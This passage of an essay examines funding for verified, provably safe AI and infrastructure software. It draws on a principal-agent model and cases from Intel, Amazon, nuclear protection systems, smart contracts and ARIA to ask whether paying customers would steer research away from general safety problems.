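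They therefore suggested projects that would make future tools more useful. These included a library of safety specifications that people could combine and adapt, a formal model of mechanical engineering, and software to translate between proof languages, so that a programmer working in Dafny could use theorems from Lean.

Two years have now passed, and the forecast was about right for small programs. It was too optimistic for harder ones, since the AI agents that verified parts of the liblzma compression library needed 70 days. But the advice doesn't depend on the exact date. Suppose a job costs £1m today, AI can do a share a of it, and the cost of that share halves every year. After two years the job costs:

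£1m × (1 − a + a/4).

If AI can do 90% of the work, as it might for routine programming and proof, waiting two years cuts the cost to £325,000. If it can do only 20%, as might be true of agreeing with a hospital and a grid operator on what counts as an acceptable power cut, the cost is still £850,000, and waiting delays everything that depends on the agreement.

This suggests spending money now on specifications, measurements and training, and later on proofs and code. It also complicates the bootstrap strategy, because a company that needs revenue soon has to build a controller with today's tools, which is very close to Goldhaber and Omohundro's example of what might be a wasted year. The company could still benefit if it kept what it learned about its customers' equipment and requirements, which would be useful even after the software was obsolete.

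### A Manhattan project

One commenter on the post thought there wasn't enough time for the full agenda, which runs from computer chips to voting systems. His "pretty confident lower bound" was a Manhattan project lasting five to ten years, even with powerful AI assistance and a lot of money. Omohundro replied that if AI improved as quickly as some people were forecasting, AIs would do most of the work. He said people would have to know what they wanted the AIs to accomplish, and could start working that out right away.

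The commenter accepted that AI could automate much of the work, but said he had been more worried about how long it takes programmers to change their habits and how long it takes to replace large amounts of existing infrastructure, especially physical equipment. Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown". He didn't think programmers would have to learn formal verification, only to realise that it was important and ask an AI to do it.

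The five-to-ten-year figure is a guess, and neither of them offered a calculation. But the commenter's second point weakens Omohundro's reply. Suppose a verified grid controller needs two years of measurements, a year of programming and proof, and two years of regulatory review. If AI reduces the programming and proof to an afternoon, the project still takes about four years.

Extra money would shorten those four years only a little. It could pay for meters on more grids or more reviewers at the regulator, but it can't recover data from last summer's heatwave if no meters were in place. The best way to save time is to start the slow parts early, before there is anything to sell. Grants can pay for that early work, whereas revenue usually arrives after most of the waiting is over.

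*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that safety will take care of itself, because people will become willing to pay for it as AI enters more critical applications. But markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves, and the technical work also takes time. Customers could therefore start paying for safety too late.

### A verified shutdown system for a nuclear reactor

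Nuclear power is a good place to look for barriers to adoption because operators already spend heavily on safety. A reactor trip system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as temperature or pressure passes a limit. Such a system is much easier to specify than an AI that manages a whole grid, so a shortage of specifications probably does not keep verified trip systems out of power stations.

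The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid the software company Galois to design a protection system in a project called HARDENS. According to Galois' *How do you modernize safety critical designs in nuclear power*, the commission wanted to know whether rigorous digital methods could produce a complex protection system at a fraction of the usual cost. Galois also built a working demonstrator, starting from the commission's written requirements and the industry's standards and ending with formally verified software and hardware. Its project page describes a processor with three cores and a mixture of handwritten and automatically generated components.

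Galois calls its approach "future-certifiable", not certified. HARDENS is better evidence about what engineers can build than about what operators will buy, because no plant appears to have reported installing the system and Galois may never have tried to sell it.

Certification is one obstacle. *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*, by Birla, Carte and colleagues who work for the commission, reports longstanding complaints from operators that approval of digital protection systems takes too long, costs too much and has an uncertain outcome. Operators also find the guidance too prescriptive, particularly on diversity, the practice of using different designs so that one fault can't disable everything. Proving one design correct does not by itself satisfy a rule that requires two different ones.

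Birla and colleagues add that the industry tries to show that a failed protection system would not add much to a plant's overall risk. An operator that believes this has little reason to pay extra for a lower failure rate. It might still pay for a proof that made approval quicker and cheaper, but only if the regulator accepted the proof in place of some of the existing evidence.

Staff are another difficulty. SpiralGen's *Security Hardened Cyber Components for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) describes an attempt to bring the methods of HACMS, the DARPA programme that protected a quadcopter from hackers, into nuclear plants. The main new challenges were making the technology usable by control engineers and fitting the industry's regulatory and commercial constraints. SpiralGen's answer was an add-on for Simulink, a design program that many control engineers already use. An engineer could assemble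 a component from blocks that SpiralGen had already specified and proved, and the add-on would generate the code. This is a good way to spend money, since changing a tool is cheaper than retraining every engineer.

### Old equipment and new liabilities

Power grids have similar problems and more old equipment to connect. On the small grid described earlier, the monitor raises the alarm when northern demand falls below 520 MW. If one substation reports its demand only once an hour, the monitor won't work properly until somebody replaces the meter. More funding can pay for the meter, but the operator may have to wait for a planned outage to install it.

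Liability is a harder problem to solve with money. Suppose a verified controller would save an operator £2m a year, and a blackout would cost £1bn. The saving disappears if the new controller raises the chance of a blackout by 0.2 percentage points a year. The supplier would need about 1,500 years of operation without a blackout, across all its customers combined, to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence from experience alone.

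A proof is supposed to replace most of that experience. But if a line failed in a heatwave, the supplier could say the proof was correct and the operator had provided the wrong limit. The operator might want the supplier to accept responsibility for the model as well as the proof. A start-up can't credibly promise to pay £1bn, so it would need an insurer or a government to guarantee the payment, and either would have to understand the model's assumptions first.

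Competition puts less pressure on grid operators than on companies elsewhere. Another commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post thought that requiring proofs in every dangerous application would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Grid operators are often monopolies, so they wouldn't lose customers by using a slightly slower or more cautious controller, but they also wouldn't lose any by keeping their existing one for another ten years.

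### Who pays for the first approval?

The first supplier to seek approval would bear most of the cost. Suppose it has to spend £20m on evidence, legal work and explaining proof certificates to the regulator, and the precedent reduces the cost to £5m for every later supplier. Each company would then prefer to let another go first. Public funders could solve this by paying for the first approval, or by paying the regulator to learn how to assess proofs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did some of this when it funded HARDENS.

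Revenue helps more afterwards. A paying customer has a reason to give the supplier access to its control room and staff, and each year of reliable operation makes the next sale easier. Progress would still be slow, because an operator might want to watch the system run for several years before relying on it.

A serious failure can raise demand for verified systems faster than any grant. One of the post's readers recalled that Intel gave academics millions of dollars for research on formal methods in the 1990s, after selling Pentium processors that made errors in division. Omohundro suspected that the big shifts towards verified systems would also come only after disasters caused by AI. He and Goldhaber wanted detailed plans ready for when citizens and politicians suddenly demanded secure infrastructure. Someone would have to pay for those plans before the disaster, while most operators still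 saw no need for them.

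## Would paying customers steer the research away from safety?

If infrastructure operators start buying verified AI, they will pay for results they can check, such as lower fuel use and fewer power cuts. They can't easily tell whether the supplier has made progress on a general definition of harm. A supplier that depends on such customers might therefore put its best people on the grid product, even if its founders care more about the definition.

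### Paying for what people can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an economic model of this problem. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills the tests cover. When a job has several parts, a bonus for one of them changes how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

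In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her time between two tasks that she finds equally tiring, and her employer can measure only one of them. For a fixed wage, she is happy to do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer asks, since she has no preference between the tasks. But if the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, an hour on that task pays more than an hour on the other, and she moves all her time to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind is a fixed wage with no bonus.

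Suppose a company has ten engineers who each work five days a week, either on a grid product or on general specification research. Neither is any use without the other, so we can score a week's work by multiplying the days spent on each. With fixed salaries and an even split, the score is 25 × 25 = 625. If the director offers a £10 bonus for each day spent on the product, engineers who don't mind which work they do will spend all 50 days on it, and the score falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

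Most engineers do mind. Suppose each would give up £200 a week to spend one day on research, a further £150 for a second day, £100 for a third, £50 for a fourth and nothing more for a fifth.

| Bonus for a day on the product | Team's product days | Team's research days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| £75 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| £125 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| £175 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| £250 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

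A moderate bonus helps because these engineers would otherwise do too little product work. Customers could similarly help a real research team by giving theorists a reason to build something people can use. But the reward does harm when it is so large that nobody does the research.

In a company, customers largely decide how big the reward is. Even if the director paid everyone a fixed salary, the company would still earn money only from the product, so whoever sets the budget would face the same temptation.

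Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how much to reward measured work when it affects the unmeasured work. If the employer can measure the product accurately and the engineers do some of each task, the result is:

best reward for an hour on the product = B₁ − d × B₂.

B₁ is the value of another hour on the product, B₂ is the value of another hour of research, and d is the number of research hours that each extra product hour displaces. If B₁ is £100, B₂ is £200 and d is 0.4, the best reward is £20. But d can be negative if work on the product makes research easier. If d is −0.4, each extra product hour adds 0.4 hours of research, and the best reward is £180.

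So the effect of customers on safety research depends heavily on d. Nobody has measured d for provable safety, but companies have bought formal verification for about thirty years, and their record gives some idea of what to expect.

### Chips after the Pentium bug

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the Pentium's division errors, discovered in 1994, to 16 missing entries in a lookup table, five of which could cause a wrong answer. About one in 9 billion values triggered the bug, but it cost Intel $475m. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a set of slides by an Intel engineer, cites a 2003 estimate that a similar mistake could by then have cost $12bn.

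Intel had helped fund academic research on verifying hardware since 1990, so its interest in the subject predated the bug. But in early 1995 the company formed its own research group, and it soon hired one of the academics behind its main verification method. By 1998, the group had verified the whole floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, and Intel began using the technology in production in 1999.

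Intel later paid a team to use proof as its main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out calculations, which implements more than 2,700 basic operations. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes the project, which took about 20 person-years. At the $200,000 per person-year assumed for seL4, that is about $4m, less than 1% of what the Pentium bug had cost. Three bugs still reached the first chips, but that was fewer than in any other major part of the design.

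Outsiders also benefited, since Intel's engineers published many of their methods. Their software grew out of an earlier system called Voss, and anyone can now download the source code of *Voss II*. Intel's rival AMD also had a division algorithm to check, and a 1996 *Conference Report* lists that work among the early applications of ACL2, a general-purpose proof program. Researchers were still using ACL2 in 2020, when *Automated and Scalable Verification of Integer Multipliers* presented a faster way to prove that multiplication circuits are correct.

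Specifications made less progress. O'Leary wrote that clear ones were "more valuable than gold", and that Intel could write them for arithmetic. For most other functions, designers still recorded what they wanted in English, tables and diagrams. More than twenty years after the Pentium bug, he listed how to improve these specifications as an open question. He also said that the effort of modelling a component's surroundings limited the use of formal methods, and called for research on the problem. By contrast, Intel had settled on its set of proof tools by 2004.

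So Intel, one of the world's richest chip companies, had a strong financial reason to care and had made proof routine, but it was still short of specifications and models. This is close to what the multitask model predicts. The Core i7 team also missed three of its five undetected bugs because of wrong specifications, though other tests caught two of those three before Intel made any chips.

Kaivola and colleagues explain why a product team tends to avoid open problems. If engineers have to solve a research problem before they can verify a design, they can't give designers quick feedback or keep to a schedule. The Core i7 team avoided a great deal of complexity by excluding memory from its model. That was sensible for a team with a deadline, but it left the harder modelling for somebody else.

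Verification teams also found it hard to get credit for their work. Ordinary testing usually found most of the bugs first, so a thorough proof might find only a few more and look like poor value. Managers can count bugs more easily than they can see the value of knowing that none remain. Intel therefore tended to reserve proof for areas where a missed bug would be especially visible and costly.

Intel did widen the scope of its proofs over time, from floating-point arithmetic to nearly all calculations in one part of the processor, and then to that part's control logic. This supports the idea that a company can start with an easy case and work outwards. But after more than a decade, proof had replaced most testing in only one of the four main parts of a processor core.

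### Cloud services and smart contracts

Amazon's cloud business had a similar reason to spend money, because a rare fault in a storage service could lose customers' data. In 2011, its engineers began writing formal specifications of their designs in TLA+, an existing language, and using a program to search for sequences of events that would break them. They found a fault in the DynamoDB database that took at least 35 steps to trigger and that human reviewers and ordinary tests had missed.

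Amazon later built tools that apply automated reasoning to access rules, so a customer can check whether strangers could read its files. It has also released Cedar, a language for writing such rules, along with a formal model and proofs that anyone can inspect. These are useful contributions to open research, and other companies can build on them.

However, Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that they knew of no feasible way to model the feedback loops that can badly slow a large system even when every component follows its design. For example, when a service slows down, its users may repeat their requests, which slows it further. Such slowdowns were among the problems that worried the engineers most. Power grids have feedback loops too, so a way to model them would have been more useful to provable safety than another check on access rules.

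Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, have also created demand for proofs. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in one called The DAO and took more than $50m. Developers now hire specialists to prove, for instance, that no sequence of transactions lets a user withdraw more than they own. This work has led to a public mathematical description of how the Ethereum network runs programs. Certora, one of the leading suppliers, made its proof software open source in 2025.

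But many of the largest losses have other causes. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5bn from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the website its staff used to approve transfers. The staff thought the transaction was routine and gave a valid approval, so a proof about what the contract does with one wouldn't have prevented the theft.

In these industries, paid work seems to have helped research on proof tools, which suggests a negative d for that kind of research. There is much less evidence that it helped with feedback loops, human deception or specifying things that are hard to define. We can't tell how much of this neglect was due to customers, because those problems would have been difficult for anyone.

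### What investors are buying now

Private investors have recently put far more money into AI that writes proofs. Upstarts' *Math-Whiz Startups Push A New Way* reported in 2025 that Harmonic, co-founded by the head of the trading app Robinhood, had raised $100m. Harmonic's chief executive said its model, Aristotle, had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The company raised another $120m later in the year, and those two amounts alone are well over twice ARIA's £59m.

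| Company | Investment | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $100m, then $120m in late 2025 | Aristotle, an AI that proves theorems, with hardware design as one area of use |
| Logical Intelligence | Not stated | Aleph, which turns code into proofs, and Noa, which looks for bugs |
| Theorem | $6m in early 2026 | Tools that combine proofs with automatic tests of software |

Eve Bodnia, the founder of Logical Intelligence, which had 16 staff when Upstarts visited, named blockchains, patient records, AI-piloted aircraft and microchips as places where mostly accurate code isn't good enough. Better software would be useful in all of these areas, and some of it would make the world safer. But it isn't obvious that a company would have to work out what it means for an AI to manipulate someone in order to sell to any of these markets.

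Quinn Dougherty, the researcher who had asked why so few donors funded guaranteed-safe AI, warned in late 2025 that this investment "doesn't turn into AI security gains by default". He thought some, perhaps most, of the mathematics companies were seeking publicity in 2025 so they could sell software quality tools in 2026. One company insisted to him that it only wanted to solve mathematical problems, but he considered it an exception. He believed people who cared about AI security would have to apply the new tools to it themselves.

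Dougherty thought a tool like Noa could help people decide which components most needed a proof when they couldn't prove everything, even though its first customers appeared to be in cryptocurrency. His concern was what the companies would choose to work on.

Customers may not want proofs. One prominent AI investor told Upstarts that most AI-generated code would probably never be formally verified. Dougherty himself repeats a rule of thumb that one kind of automatic testing gives 80% of the value of a proof for 20% of the effort. Suppose a proof costs £100,000 and is worth £150,000. By that rule, the tests cost £20,000 and are worth £120,000, so the customer gains £100,000 from the tests and only £50,000 from the proof. A supplier that follows demand would sell the tests, which can't rule out the rare failure that matters most for safety.

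At the end of 2025, after the new money had begun to arrive, Dougherty wrote that somebody should fund an organisation to help people work out what their specifications should say and check that they had got them right, and he asked whether anyone was working on this. His question suggests that investors had not made this work a priority, although ARIA was already funding some of it. He may have overlooked that or wanted a more dedicated effort.

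### Does the paid work transfer?

The bootstrap strategy doesn't need customers to care about general safety, as long as the work they pay for contributes to it. But Dalrymple's criteria for early applications excluded the hardest modelling problems.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds sees the same weakness in the wider case for guaranteed-safe AI. He complains that when advocates discuss its feasibility, they talk about closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language. But they argue that it is important because the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI, much of which works in open domains. He concedes that different people often make the two arguments. Still, a funder who accepts both could pay for a safe grid controller in the belief that it will lead to a safe general-purpose assistant.

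Nora Ammann replies that each application may be narrow, but the workflow that produces it is general. The same tools could help engineers model a power grid and then a supply chain. She thinks more domains are suitable than people expect, though chatbots are not among them.

This is a good answer for domains that differ mainly in their details. Suppose the shared tools cost £4m, and each new domain also needs £6m of modelling and specification. Ten projects would cost £100m if each built its own tools, but £64m if they shared them. If nobody knows how to write the specification for a domain, sharing tools would still cut £4m from the project's cost, but the project couldn't start.

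| What a grid contract might produce | Where else it could help |
|---|---|
| A faster proof checker | Almost any verified system |
| Better ways to question experts | Any domain where experts know the answer |
| A model of how voltage and frequency change | Mostly other grids |
| A list of hospitals that must keep their power | That operator's area |
| Experience of getting a proof past a regulator | Other regulated industries |

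A definition of manipulation doesn't appear in the table, because no part of the contract calls for one.

Ammann also replies that hardened infrastructure itself reduces risk. If a rogue AI or a terrorist can't break into the grid, they can do less damage, whether or not anyone learns something general from protecting it. Ammann hopes securing it would also give society a better chance of managing later, more dangerous AI. On this view, some of the paid work is already safety research, so it matters less if the rest doesn't transfer.

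The argument is stronger for security than for efficiency. A proof that an attacker can't take over a substation directly protects against rogue AI, whereas a proof that an AI's dispatch orders stay within limits mainly protects the grid from that AI.

Even for security, operators are likely to buy less protection than society needs. Suppose a blackout would cost an operator £50m in repairs, fines and lost sales, and everyone else £950m. A proof that cuts the annual chance of a blackout by one percentage point is worth £10m a year to society but only £500,000 to the operator. If the proof costs £2m a year, the operator won't buy it unless a regulator requires it or someone else contributes.

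The most reusable components have a similar problem. Fisher and colleagues argue that most software doesn't need to be verified, and that the best candidates are those that people can build other trustworthy systems on, such as compilers, file systems and cryptographic code. Every operator would benefit from a verified file system, but each would prefer that another pay for it. Some companies do share such work. In late 2025, BlueRock released its specifications and proofs for NOVA, a small program that separates systems running on the same computer.

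Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable, but says it could only be part of an AI safety agenda, not one in itself. In the same discussion, another commenter pointed out that a determined government could probably steal models from the leading AI companies. If a company builds an AI it can control and a rival steals a copy, the rival may use it recklessly. Verified software could make that theft harder. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to buy something that also matters for safety, which makes them better aligned customers in this respect than grid operators.

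Ammann suggests another use that infrastructure customers wouldn't ask for. Governments might agree to limit how much computing power anyone uses to train an AI, and a data centre's operator could then prove that it had stayed within the limit without revealing trade secrets. Proof tools developed for industry could help, but governments would have to pay for the rest of the system, including hardware that everyone trusts.

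### A public programme narrowed too

A research programme can move towards easier problems without any pressure from customers. ARIA had no revenue to protect, but it still made cybersecurity its first application and cancelled the next round of work on physical systems. If a company had done the same, it would have looked like a clear case of customers steering the research.

Dougherty made a smaller move in the same direction, though nobody was paying him to sell software to grid operators. In late 2025, he renamed his newsletter from *Progress in GSAI* to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* He had recently received a grant to work on that subject, and had come to think there was more to gain from relatively easy and uncontroversial work that wouldn't happen by default.

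Researchers without customers may still leave the neglected problems alone. The volunteers and academics who designed open-source chips had no customers and so had more freedom than Intel's engineers, but *Hardware Verification In An Open Source Context* (2019) observed that they had not faced the pressures that make companies invest in verification. Their devices often had few users and less demanding uses.

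ARIA did keep paying for mathematical languages that can describe physical systems and deep uncertainty, which a company selling verified software could probably do without. According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, the programme will also try to move from software to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools improve, and may hold another competition for applications in 2027. A company might make the same promise, but it would need customers for those later stages or enough profit to pay for them itself.

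The better test of commercial drift is therefore whether a programme continues its general research after narrowing its applications. If a company moved from grids to firewalls and also stopped its work on models of physical systems, customers would be a likely cause. If it continued that work for several years without a buyer, it would have resisted the pressure that the multitask model describes.

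### Can anyone protect the research?

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several ways to protect work that is hard to measure. An employer can pay fixed wages, restrict outside work, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. In the ten-engineer example, the director could permanently assign five engineers to research on fixed salaries and offer the other five a bonus for product work. If nobody could switch groups, the score would return to 625 however large the bonus was.

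Intel did something like this. Its research laboratory developed the verification methods for several years before product teams depended on them, and its laboratories also did later exploratory work. This arrangement produced excellent tools, but O'Leary's list of open questions suggests that a separate laboratory isn't enough if its owner has more pressing research needs than general specifications.

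Once a company publishes a tool as open source, it can't take that tool away from other researchers, even if it later changes its business. ARIA still intends to publish its tools openly. Companies will sometimes publish valuable work without a public funder requiring it, as Amazon, BlueRock and Certora have done.

An open licence helps protect past work, but it doesn't make anybody continue the research. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that contractors who own an asset have a reason to look after it, even when customers reward them only for immediate output. A company that owns a library of specifications would have a similar reason to improve it. If the library is open to everyone, the company gains less from each improvement and may wait for others to make them.

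Someone also has to maintain the tools, and ARIA cancelled the competition to create the machine-learning organisation that would have done this. Ammann now says the programme's open questions include how to maintain the tools in the long term and how to commercialise applications without weakening the trust that makes them valuable.

That organisation would also have tested whether non-profit governance can resist commercial pressure. In its June 2025 call, ARIA asked applicants how they would make important features, such as non-profit status, as hard as possible to change. It also asked how they would choose and replace board members, reward staff, and pay for computing power without compromising the board's independence. These are sensible questions, but ARIA never chose a winner, so nobody knows whether the answers would have worked. Dougherty briefly wondered whether the difficulty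 of getting these incentives right had contributed to the cancellation, but he doubted it because ARIA must have known about it from the start.

OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be to keep such a structure unchanged. It began as a non-profit in 2015, then created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors were likely to give. After a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit held about 26% of the company, although it kept the power to appoint the directors. A supplier of grid software would need much less capital than OpenAI, so it might keep its original structure more easily. But if it tried to train its own frontier models, it would need investors for the same reason OpenAI did.

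Companies can also reserve part of their budget for research, but that promise is easy to break when the same managers control the rest of the budget. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

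A reserved budget also needs a definition of safety research. Suppose a company earns £20m a year and promises to spend 20% of it, or £4m, on safety. If it can count improvements to its grid model, it could keep the promise without spending anything on problems that customers ignore. Whoever checks the spending would have to be able to distinguish a specification that helps one operator from one that helps the field.

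An outside body could hold the money instead. For example, a public funder could make its grants conditional on the company paying 5% of any later sales to an independent research foundation. On annual sales of £20m, the foundation would receive £1m a year, and the company's managers couldn't move it back to the grid product. A young company that needs the grant might accept this condition, since it would owe nothing until it had sales. A company with revenue and investors would be much more likely to refuse.
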